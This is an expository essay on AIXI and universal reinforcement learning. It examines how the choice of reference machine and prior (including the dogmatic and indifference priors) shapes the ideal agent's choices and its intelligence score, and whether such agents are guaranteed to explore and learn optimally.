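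In an optimisation problem, each action is a candidate solution, and better candidates earn a higher reward. Suppose there are two candidates, each with an unknown penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The agent tries one and finds that its penalty is 2. The other has an expected penalty of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next round will never try it. But the other candidate has a one-in-four chance of having a penalty of 1, and the agent can return to the first if it doesn't. Over n more rounds, keeping the first candidate gives a total penalty of 2n, while trying the other once and then keeping the better one gives an average total of 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1). Trying the other candidate is better on average if n is greater than 3.

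Learning from labelled examples also fits this framework. The environment shows the agent objects with their names, sometimes omits a name, and rewards the agent for supplying it.

Putting a problem in this form doesn't make it easier to solve. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The length of any route is easy to calculate, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find the shortest. Hutter concedes that giving such a problem to AIXI replaces a hard calculation with an impossible one. The reformulation is more useful when nobody can write down the function to maximise. For example, if the goal is to paint a picture that a particular person will enjoy, the agent has to learn the function from that person's reactions.

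### Where the theory becomes normative

The equality of score and value is a theorem, and AIXI has the highest score by definition. Neither fact implies that an agent ought to choose as AIXI would. That normative claim requires the agent to maximise expected reward according to its probabilities, and requires those probabilities to start from the universal prior. Expected-utility theory already contains the first requirement but not the second.

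Bayesian updating needs no separate justification if the last round is fixed. The best plan made at the start specifies an action for every possible history, and it is still the best plan when one of those histories occurs. An agent that follows this plan acts as if it were updating its probabilities by Bayes' rule. An agent that always looks a fixed number of rounds ahead may change its plan as new rounds come within that range.

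The theory doesn't specify what an agent ought to want. In AIXI, the environment supplies the reward. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function of the history and prove that a best policy exists for each one.

The theory also leaves open how far ahead the agent should look, which can matter a great deal. In an example from Hutter, an agent that works n days in a row can then take n² days off, and only days off bring reward. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it lives forever, working one more day always earns a longer holiday, so it never stops working and never gets any reward. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward excludes this environment.

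### AIXI and Savage's agent

Savage's agent also has one set of probabilities and maximises expected utility. The difference is that Savage lets the agent choose its prior. In the left–right game, if the 5-bit environment has probability p, trying right once pays when

m > (1 − p) / p

That is, the number of rounds must exceed the odds against the 5-bit environment. With p = 0.2 the threshold is 4 rounds, and with p = 0.01 it is 99. An agent with p = 0 never tries right. Savage's axioms allow all three agents, while AIXI's prior, for a given reference machine, allows only the one with p = 0.2. Hutter presents the universal prior as the answer to how to choose prior probabilities, an "old question left open by subjectivists".

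Savage derived his theory from axioms about preferences, so anyone who rejects it has to reject an axiom. But Hutter had no such derivation of the universal prior, and in 2003 he suggested, as a topic for further research, looking for axioms that characterise AIXI.

Expected-utility theory also assumes that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, but in a semimeasure they may add up to less. Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI's generalised form can fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory if histories that break off count as outcomes with their own utilities. Their other way of handling the shortfall leads to imprecise probability, which uses a set of distributions instead of a single one.

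### Is AIXI a standard of rationality?

Hutter's best argument for AIXI as a standard is that it states a problem nobody had stated precisely. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because no one has defined exactly what a driver has to achieve in an unknown world. AIXI gives a definition that covers any task with a reward. Hutter calls it a "gold standard" for practical programs and compares it to minimax, which chess programs approximate because they can't search every line of play. On this view it doesn't matter that AIXI is incomputable, because people can use it as a guide without ever reaching it.

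In 2009 Hutter knew of no competing theory to compare AIXI with. *A Model-Free Universal AI* has since proposed an alternative, an agent that averages over ways of predicting its own future reward instead of over models of the environment.

Hutter also suggests that AIXI may be optimal by construction, like the solutions to some simpler problems. In one such problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A common Bayesian approach treats every possible chance as equally likely at first and then maximises expected winnings. Many statisticians call the resulting strategy optimal, although Hutter acknowledges that other approaches also have good justifications. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the strategy is best for a gambler with that prior, and a gambler who knew something about casinos would start from a different one.

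AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that it is the ideal agent. Hutter first defined a ranking in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. He designed this ranking to reflect AIXI's equations, and Legg and Hutter say that they derived the score from it. Someone who doubts that AIXI is the ideal agent therefore has the same reason to doubt the score.

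Leike calls Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", because an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its universal prior is bad.

Wyeth answered AIXI's critics in January 2025 in a post titled *Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI*. Wyeth's general defence is that most of the criticisms are too informal for anyone to tell whether they are correct, or why. Even critics usually accept AIXI as an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting, so Wyeth wants them to prove exactly where it fails, just as complexity theorists have often turned obstacles into theorems. Wyeth has since called the original title a drastic overstatement, and now considers many of the criticisms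 roughly right but not formal enough.

One of these criticisms concerns causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. AIXI reasons this way, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that others could exploit an AI that does. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the clear one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because their contents can no longer change, yet players who take only the closed box end up richer.

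Wyeth tentatively replies that a predictor would usually have to simulate the player. A player who might be the simulation has a causal reason to leave the clear box, because that choice may put the money in the closed one. If the predictor can instead work out the choice from the player's code without running it, Wyeth regards the problem as one of engineering and security. The first reply works only if the player can't tell that it is the original. In the second, Wyeth concedes that an agent can lose money by following the theory, but denies that a theory of choice has to prevent this.

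Wyeth responds to the problem of bad priors by saying that a universal prior never perfectly expressed ignorance, because the choice of reference machine builds in some knowledge. Wyeth adds that an agent is right not to try an experiment it considers too dangerous. This defends AIXI's conduct well given its beliefs, but Savage's theory already defends any consistent agent in the same way. Wyeth also gives up the claim that there is one correct prior for an agent that knows nothing.

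AIXI is still more demanding than Savage's theory in one respect, because all its versions must give some weight to every computable environment.

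## How the choice of programming language changes the result

Every version of AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, but the size of each weight depends on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine multiplies or divides any weight by at most a constant factor. This bound limits how much a bad choice of machine can hurt a predictor's performance, but it does very little to limit the harm to an agent's.

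### Why predictors recover and agents may not

Suppose a predictor considers two sequences, all zeros and all ones, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. On another machine, the program for all zeros is two bits longer and the program for all ones is two bits shorter, which swaps the weights. If the sequence is all zeros, a predictor using the other machine gets the first digit wrong. That digit rules out the all-ones sequence, so the two predictors agree from then on.

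The same swap can permanently harm an agent in Hutter's pair of heaven and hell environments, where the first action decides all later rewards. AIXI now takes the action that leads to heaven in the environment that used to be less likely. If the other environment is the true one, that action leads to hell, and AIXI learns this immediately but cannot leave.

Even without a trap of this kind, an agent gets less evidence than a predictor. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it keeps getting evidence against a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but not necessarily the rewards of actions it avoids. If its prior makes it avoid a good action, AIXI may never find out that the action was good.

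The theorem is also of little help with short histories. Sterkenburg notes that for any two fixed machines, a sequence's complexities per symbol converge as the sequence gets longer. But for any fixed sequence, we can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. An agent making its first choice has no history, so its choice depends entirely on the prior.

### A machine on which one environment decides the score

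Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how to build a machine on which a single chosen environment determines nearly the whole Legg–Hutter score. On this machine, the program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. The program for any other environment is a long row of zeros followed by that environment's program on an ordinary machine. If the row has 11 zeros, the weights of all the other environments add up to less than 1/2048.

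On an ordinary machine, perfect play at chess adds practically nothing to an agent's score. On Hibbard's machine, with chess as the chosen environment, an agent that earns full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5, while one that earns nothing at chess scores less than 0.0005, however well it does elsewhere.

Hibbard's extended version of the paper (2008) uses this construction against AIXI. In its first hundred rounds, for example, AIXI can meet only finitely many histories, so a finite table can list all its moves. An environment that contains this table can deny AIXI any reward in those rounds and give some rival full reward throughout them. If those rounds carry most of the reward and the environment has a one-bit program on the machine used for scoring, the rival outscores AIXI. The proof that AIXI has the highest score still holds, because it assumes that the agent and the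 score use the same machine, and here they use different ones.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter proved that a bad machine can also ruin AIXI's choices. Their first example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m rounds. Suppose the agent can go left or right in each round. On the new machine, every program starts with m extra bits, one for each round. If the bit for a round is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing the agent's action to an ordinary machine; if it is 0, the action passes through unchanged.

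For every program that rewards going left in the next round, there is now an equally long program that rewards going right and differs only in the extra bit for that round. The agent can't learn which direction will be rewarded, because each round has its own bit and earlier rounds carry no information about later ones. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random, and AIXI's choice depends only on how it breaks ties.

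This machine is easy to recognise as odd, because for a lifetime of a million rounds it has no program shorter than a million bits. It also has to be designed for a particular lifetime, and the proof no longer applies if the agent lives longer. The machine is a poor choice for prediction too. Every sequence has a complexity of over a million bits, so the limit on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor guarantees nothing about its first million guesses.

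### The dogmatic prior

The other example is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy, however foolish, and call it π. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that copies the universal mixture ξ exactly for as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays zero, and it goes on paying zero forever. They then mix ν with the ordinary mixture. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

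ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ has 0.005. The new mixture is still universal, because every environment keeps a positive share of its old weight. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic, because the agent keeps following π to avoid hell.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and is considering whether to continue. Let v be the reward that ξ predicts for following π from now on, on a scale where 1 is the most the agent could still get. After rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the comparison is:

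| | Probability | Value of following π | Value of leaving π |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν, the copy with the punishment | 0.990 | v | 0 |
| ξ, the ordinary mixture | 0.0099 | v | at most 1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **v** | **at most 0.0099** |

Deviating from π has a value below 0.01, even if it would lead to maximum reward from then on according to ξ. AIXI therefore follows π whenever v is above 0.01.

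While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule keeps the odds between them at 100 to 1. The agent could learn whether the punishment is real only by leaving π, which AIXI never does while it has more than 0.01 to lose. Seeing a thousand other people leave π unharmed wouldn't change the odds either, because ν punishes only the agent's own departures and so predicts this as well as ξ does.

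In the game where going left always gives a reward of 0.5 and going right gives either 0 or 1, an agent with the ordinary weights tries going right once if it has more than four rounds left. With a dogmatic prior for the policy "always go left", the agent never tries going right while it expects more than 0.01 from going left, even if it has a billion rounds left.

Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right and the others wrong, an AIXI that is dogmatic about π also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that looks only one round ahead avoids this problem. When π is about to guess wrong, the agent expects no reward in the next round anyway, so it loses nothing by making the other guess.

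This prior penalizes every ordinary environment by about seven bits. The penalty would hardly affect Solomonoff's predictor, because it would raise the limit on the predictor's errors on a computable sequence by only about seven.

The environment ν contains a copy of the whole universal mixture, but the trick doesn't require this. Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture. Each environment in the class gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and the prior gives the twin far more weight than the original. A Bayesian agent with a much smaller class of environments than AIXI's can be dogmatic in the same way, if someone is free to reweight its prior and the class includes environments with permanent punishments.

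### What happens to the score

The dogmatic prior makes the Legg–Hutter score depend on the machine. A policy that minimizes reward has the lowest score on an ordinary machine, and a finite table that copies enough of its early moves scores almost as low. The table is computable, so some dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it until later rewards have little effect on the score. This AIXI has the highest possible score on the machine that defines its prior and almost the lowest on the ordinary one.

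Changing the machine that defines the score, instead of the one that defines the agent, can also make AIXI score badly. Given the first action of an AIXI defined on an ordinary machine, we can build a scoring machine that puts 99% of the weight on an environment where that action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. That AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

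For every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

On some machines the score hardly measures anything. Leike and Hutter give 99.9% of the weight to one heaven-or-hell environment and the remaining 0.1% to the ordinary mixture. Every policy then scores either above 0.999, if its first action leads to heaven, or below 0.001, if its first action leads to hell. The score depends almost entirely on that first action, and an agent that knows nothing can only guess which action leads to heaven.

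None of this refutes Genewein and colleagues' claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. But the claim is much weaker than it sounds. Leike and Hutter proved that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least in the situations the policy can lead to. So requiring a prior to give every computable environment some weight excludes some beliefs, but no way of behaving over a fixed lifetime.

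### Are the bad machines just unnatural?

One could object that nobody would use such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. They hope the examples will help in the search for a natural one. Their results show that universality alone can't guarantee that AIXI behaves well, but leave open how it would behave with, say, an ordinary programming language as its reference machine.

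One could try to exclude contrived machines by requiring a short translator between any acceptable machine and an ordinary one. This rules out the indifference prior's machine, where running an ordinary program takes m extra bits, but not the dogmatic prior's, where it takes only about 7 extra bits at ε = 0.01. A rule strict enough to forbid 7-bit translators would probably also exclude most ordinary programming languages. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, so it is long if π is complicated, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

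The rule also needs an ordinary machine to measure from. If we measured from a dogmatic machine instead, every machine except that one would need a translator. As Leike and Hutter say, limiting the length of translators only moves the choice to a different machine.

Symmetry is useful only up to a point as a test of a prior. It counts against the dogmatic prior, which punishes leaving π far more often than following π, whereas on an ordinary machine programs for the two kinds of punishment should be about equally long. But a prior that treats all sequences of actions exactly alike is the indifference prior, which gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. A useful prior has to treat some actions differently from others, and symmetry can't determine which.

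Hibbard proposes using an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. He first considers avoiding the problem by giving equal weight to each environment in a finite set, since the physical universe holds at most about 10^90 bits. The universe also never returns to exactly the same state, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Hibbard proved that if all environments of a given size that never repeat a state have equal weight, then every agent has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. An agent can learn nothing about the future from the past in such a collection.

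So some environments must count more than others, and Hibbard favors those that resemble the physical world. Short programs that calculate with numbers tend to respond similarly to similar actions, which lets an agent learn from situations only roughly like the present one. He also sets a minimum program length, so that a few tiny environments can't determine the result. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it makes the weights depend on what people already know about physics, while the universal prior was supposed to suit an agent that knows nothing.

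### Müller's search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find the natural machines using mathematics alone. He starts with a string of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^-1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints the string when given the input 0 and passes anything that follows a 1 to the ordinary machine, so the string's probability on it is more than 1/2. The second machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the second. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate.

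To turn this into a measure, Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit of input, it processes the rest as a possibly different machine would, so feeding it random bits produces a walk from machine to machine. (If one value of the next bit would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other value.) If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. Müller could then average over all the machines, weighted by these shares, without choosing one.

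The walk never settles into a stable pattern. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If a machine in the chain reads only zeros, the walk goes back to an ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves to the next machine in the chain. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third, and the product of all these chances is about 0.29. A walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never coming back, which is why it never settles. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine usually turns into a slightly modified copy of itself.

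He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we rename the outputs of all machines by some computable rule, such as exchanging zeros and ones. Every machine then imitates the renamed versions of the machines it imitated before, so the walk is the same. A string and its renamed version must therefore have the same probability. But different rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, and they can't all have the same positive probability.

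People do this kind of renaming whenever they describe physical things. One physicist might record the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another might list the velocities first. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of the same ambiguity.

Excluding complicated renamings while allowing simple ones requires a way to tell them apart, which again depends on a machine. For example, one might consider it harmless to exchange zeros and ones, but not to exchange the string "0" for a particular string of a million coin tosses.

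Müller found smaller collections of machines in which the walk settles. In one example, a certain string of bits returns every machine to the same starting point. If the string is ten bits long, the walk has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of returning there during any ten steps, so it keeps returning. But someone has to choose the string and the starting point, and renaming the outputs gives another collection that is equally natural.

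### Recent proposals

Averaging over machines with weights chosen by hand doesn't remove the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studied a predictor that gives a weight to every universal machine, averages their priors, and updates the weights as it sees more data. He proved that every such average is the prior of some single universal machine, and that every universal machine's prior can be written as such an average. Young regards this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines, since any useful special class of priors must restrict the weights. The result also means that some averages are dogmatic, because some machines have dogmatic priors.

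*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) replaces the search for absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible a piece of information is to a particular learner, given everything the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. In the paper's version of Solomonoff's method, the reference machine can look things up in a store of the learner's existing information. People can agree on one basic machine and keep their preferred languages in their own stores, where the machine can find them with a short pointer.

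Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this one only if its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, because a learner that has a better language can use it. But the guarantee covers only probabilistic predictions scored by logarithmic loss, which Solomonoff's theorem also uses. It fails if the predictor has to commit to 0 or 1. Putnam's construction then gives a sequence on which every guess is wrong, while either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would occur naturally, and suspect that a weaker guarantee is possible. Still, an agent has to commit to an action each time it acts, and its actions also affect what it sees next, which their theorem doesn't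 cover.

Another option is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as normal practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for a theory of what an observer should expect to see. This works well for prediction, where many theorems hold on every machine. But it would rule out any conclusion about which action AIXI should take over a fixed lifetime, because for any action in any situation, some universal machine makes that action the best one.

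### The prior as a personal starting point

The remaining possibility is that the prior isn't meant to be the same for everyone. Sterkenburg describes this as the established view among Bayesians, going back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage. On this view, a prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, which suit some circumstances and not others, and nothing can justify them absolutely. Choosing a universal machine is another way of choosing the weights.

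On this view, the dogmatic AIXI reasons correctly from a strange assumption, much like Savage's mountaineer who is certain of sunshine. The view is consistent, and I think it is the most reasonable one because the search for a natural machine has failed. But anyone who accepts it has to give up Hutter's claim to have told subjectivists which prior to use.

Dependence on the programming language is a smaller problem when the theory is used to score agents than when it is used as a standard for how an agent should choose. People who want to compare agents can agree on a language before they know which agents they will score, so nobody can pick one to reward or punish a particular agent. An agent acting alone in an unfamiliar world has nobody to make such an agreement with, and if its language is a bad one, it may never find out.

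## Exploration and what the ideal agent is guaranteed to learn

Even a prior that isn't dogmatic can keep an agent from learning whether another action is better. Suppose an agent plays the left–right game forever and discounts later rewards with γ = 0.7. As before, left always gives a reward of 0.5, while right always gives 0 (with probability 0.8) or always gives 1 (with probability 0.2). Always going left has a value of 0.5. Trying right once and then taking the better action has a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.48, so the Bayes-optimal agent goes left. It learns nothing from this and faces the same choice in the next round, so it goes left forever, even if right would have given twice the reward. With γ above 0.75, it would try right in the first round.

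Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that Bayesian agents can fail even when they consider only finitely many deterministic environments and give each a positive weight.

### Two kinds of learning

The agent in this example predicts the results of its own behaviour perfectly, since it expects 0.5 a round and gets it. It expects an average of 0.2 from a step to the right, which is wrong in both environments, and it never collects the evidence that would correct this. It has learned the value of the policy it follows, which is called on-policy learning, but not the value of other policies, which would be off-policy learning.

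AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of the policy it follows. If an agent follows any policy π in a computable environment μ, the value that the universal mixture ξ predicts for π converges to π's true value in μ with probability 1. This follows from dominance, as in Solomonoff's theorem, because once π supplies the actions, only the sequence of percepts remains to be predicted. Leike stresses that π's true value can still be far below the best value available. For example, a commuter who always takes the same bridge learns how long that route takes but not whether the tunnel is faster.

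To say that an agent learns enough, one therefore needs a standard that compares its policy with policies it doesn't follow.

### Pareto optimality excludes nothing

In the class of all computable environments, AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. Leike and Hutter give a short proof of this.

Suppose some rival policy did better than π in one environment and at least as well in all the others. Then the two policies must act differently after some history that both can produce. Say π goes left and the rival goes right. Consider an environment that shows the percepts in that history whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is left and 0 forever otherwise. π gets more reward than the rival here, which contradicts the assumption. This environment belongs to the class even if no program can compute π, because its own program only has to store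 a finite history and one action.

Leike extended the proof to policies that randomise, using an environment that rewards an action π takes with higher probability than the rival does. The result also holds for much smaller classes of environments, because the environment in the proof is simple.

### The self-optimising theorem

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Their claim rests on a theorem Hutter published in 2002. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, its value from the present round onwards approaches the best that any policy could still achieve. Under this theorem, if a class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal agent for that class is also self-optimising.

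The proof compares how far each policy's value falls short of the best achievable. Averaged over environments according to the agent's current beliefs, the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall is never larger than the other policy's. If the other policy's shortfall goes to zero in every environment, the Bayes-optimal agent's average shortfall does too. The true environment keeps a positive share of the agent's belief, so the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall there must also go to zero.

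The theorem applies, for example, to worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided its planning horizon keeps growing. A policy can then ignore its past and explore from scratch at any time. Exploring for 1,000 rounds takes up a tenth of a 10,000-round horizon but only a thousandth of a million-round one.

The theorem's condition fails for the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising for that class. Suppose that someone else has been choosing the actions and has always gone left, for a reward of 0.5 each round. Going right would lead to a reward of 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in another. The history is the same in both, so an agent that takes over can't tell which one it is in without going right. If it goes right, it gets nothing from then on in the second environment, and if it keeps going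 left, it misses half the reward in the first.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's prior covers only the class in question. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, so the theorem guarantees nothing about AIXI, even if its actual environment is an easy one, such as a row of slot machines. Leike notes that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay forever at any machine that pays something.

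Leike adds that the theorem has caused much confusion because Hutter's statement of it doesn't make clear where the histories come from. The theorem shows that AIXI could make good use of a history in which some other policy had explored thoroughly, but AIXI may never produce such a history by following its own policy.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards that apply only to the histories an agent's own policy produces. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its average shortfall over all rounds so far goes to zero. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of rounds they take up goes to zero.

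Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, another never pays, and an agent chooses the bad one in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million rounds, so its average shortfall is about 0.00002 and still falling, which meets the weak standard. But with γ = 0.95, its shortfall in the round of each mistake is at least 0.05, however late the mistake comes, so it fails the strong standard.

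### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ in which going left gives a reward of 0.5, while going right starts a long trip without any reward. Later trips are longer, so the value at the start of a trip in round t is at most 1/t. Suppose AIXI kept making such trips forever. By on-policy learning, the value it expects at the start of a trip would approach the true value, and therefore zero. But everything AIXI sees agrees with μ, so μ never loses weight. If μ has a weight of 0.001, always going left has an expected value of at least 0.0005 in every round. AIXI would eventually expect less than that from a trip and go left instead, so it makes only finitely many trips.

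A second environment is identical to μ until AIXI has made its last trip, after which going right leads to a reward of 1 in every round. AIXI has seen nothing to distinguish the two environments, so it keeps going left and misses half the available reward forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

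The proof applies to every Bayes-optimal agent that gives positive weight to all computable environments, so no choice of reference machine would make AIXI asymptotically optimal. A better machine could still change when AIXI stops exploring and what it has found by then.

### No deterministic policy explores enough

Lattimore and Hutter then showed that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments under any computable discounting rule.

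The proof starts with an environment where going up gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, a policy that went down six times in a row infinitely often would fall more than 0.1 short of the optimal value each time. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some round T. A second environment is identical until round T, but after that a sixth consecutive step down gives a reward of 1, and so does every later step down. The policy never gets this reward because it no longer takes six steps down in a row. Its value never exceeds 0.5, while a policy that started going down at this point would have a value of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

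The argument works only if there is a last round in which the policy explores, and a randomized policy may not have one. If it explores in round t with probability 1/t, the probability of exploring goes to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million rounds and 21 after a billion.

No deterministic computable policy meets even the weak standard. For each such policy, there is a computable environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy never gets any reward there, although full reward is available in every round. Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment is about as complex as the policy itself and would have to be adversarial, which most of the world doesn't seem to be.

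What an agent can be guaranteed to learn also depends on the discounting rule. If its horizon grows in proportion to its age, then in some environments it can find the best rewards only by exploring for as long as it has already lived. An agent in round 1,000 would have to explore until round 2,000, and later do the same on a larger scale. It would then act suboptimally for a fixed share of its life, so no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard under such a rule.

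### Agents that explore more

Where the weak standard can be met, the usual method is to add exploration to an agent that otherwise does what seems best. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that fits the history. In round k, it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k rounds. It explores in roughly a hundred of its first million rounds. If its chosen environment keeps leading to bad decisions, some burst will eventually happen to follow the truly best policy long enough to refute that environment. The agent is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting.

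Random actions are an inefficient way to learn. Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and plan their actions to learn as much as possible. One version maximises information gain, the expected fall in the uncertainty of its beliefs. In the left–right game, an agent with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Going right removes all of it and going left removes none, so this agent goes right immediately. Other versions look for percepts they consider improbable. This works in deterministic environments, but these agents, like agents with a novelty bonus, can get stuck watching random noise.

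BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, combines this agent with AIXI. Before each decision, it calculates how much information it could gain within its planning horizon. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it seeks information for one whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

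Thompson sampling is an older method, described by William Thompson in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, and then draws again. In the left–right game it has a one-in-five chance of going right at each draw, so it soon learns what reward going right gives. If the environment it draws is too optimistic, the agent gets lower rewards than expected and believes in that environment less. It may learn nothing from an environment that is too pessimistic, but it eventually draws a better one.

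Leike proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every computable environment, under any discounting rule. It can still make serious mistakes infinitely often, because it commits to each environment it draws for a whole horizon, even when changing course would be better. Leike left open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard, although later papers describe it as doing so.

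This extra exploration can greatly reduce reward. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with 100 rounds to play stays at the first machine and earns 1 less in total than a player who knew the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less than that player.

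An optimistic agent acts as though the most favourable environment that still fits its history is the true one. In the left–right game it tries right first, since 1 is the most it could get. If the set of environments is finite and all of them are deterministic, the agent rules out at least one each time it gets less reward than it expected, so this can happen only finitely many times. Sunehag and Hutter proved that such agents are asymptotically optimal in any finite class, and in infinite classes that are compact, which roughly means that finitely many environments can approximate all the rest. The class of all computable environments is too large for this result to apply.

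For some years nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in general environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented one called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually acts as AIXI would, but it sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", the plan expected to yield the most information over a given number of rounds. The chance of taking a step is proportional to the information the expedition is expected to yield, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)) for an expedition of m rounds.

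Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition. It completes a three-round expedition only if it randomly chooses to continue in every round, with a chance of at most 1 in 36 each time, or about 1 in 47,000 overall. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent that had to finish every long expedition would plummet infinitely often. Inq's prior is slightly steeper than the universal prior, which makes its total uncertainty finite. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the chance of exploring goes to zero, and Inq's predictions of the results of every expedition become accurate. The proof requires the horizon to stay within a fixed limit.

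### The agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximations of several of these agents in simulated mazes. Most of the mazes had 10 × 10 tiles, one of which hid a dispenser that gave 100 points with 75% probability. An agent lost 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could sense only whether the adjacent tiles were walls. The best policy was to find the dispenser and stay there, for an average of 75 points a round. The agents usually planned six moves ahead, and the scores are averages over 50 runs.

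The approximations of AIXI effectively stopped exploring around round 150. They explored more of the maze when they didn't know its layout at the start than when only the dispenser's location was unknown. In a 20 × 20 maze, AIXI settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one elsewhere. The agent that maximised information gain came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of its maze by round 440. When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the agents that looked for improbable percepts stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because only its random rewards were still surprising.

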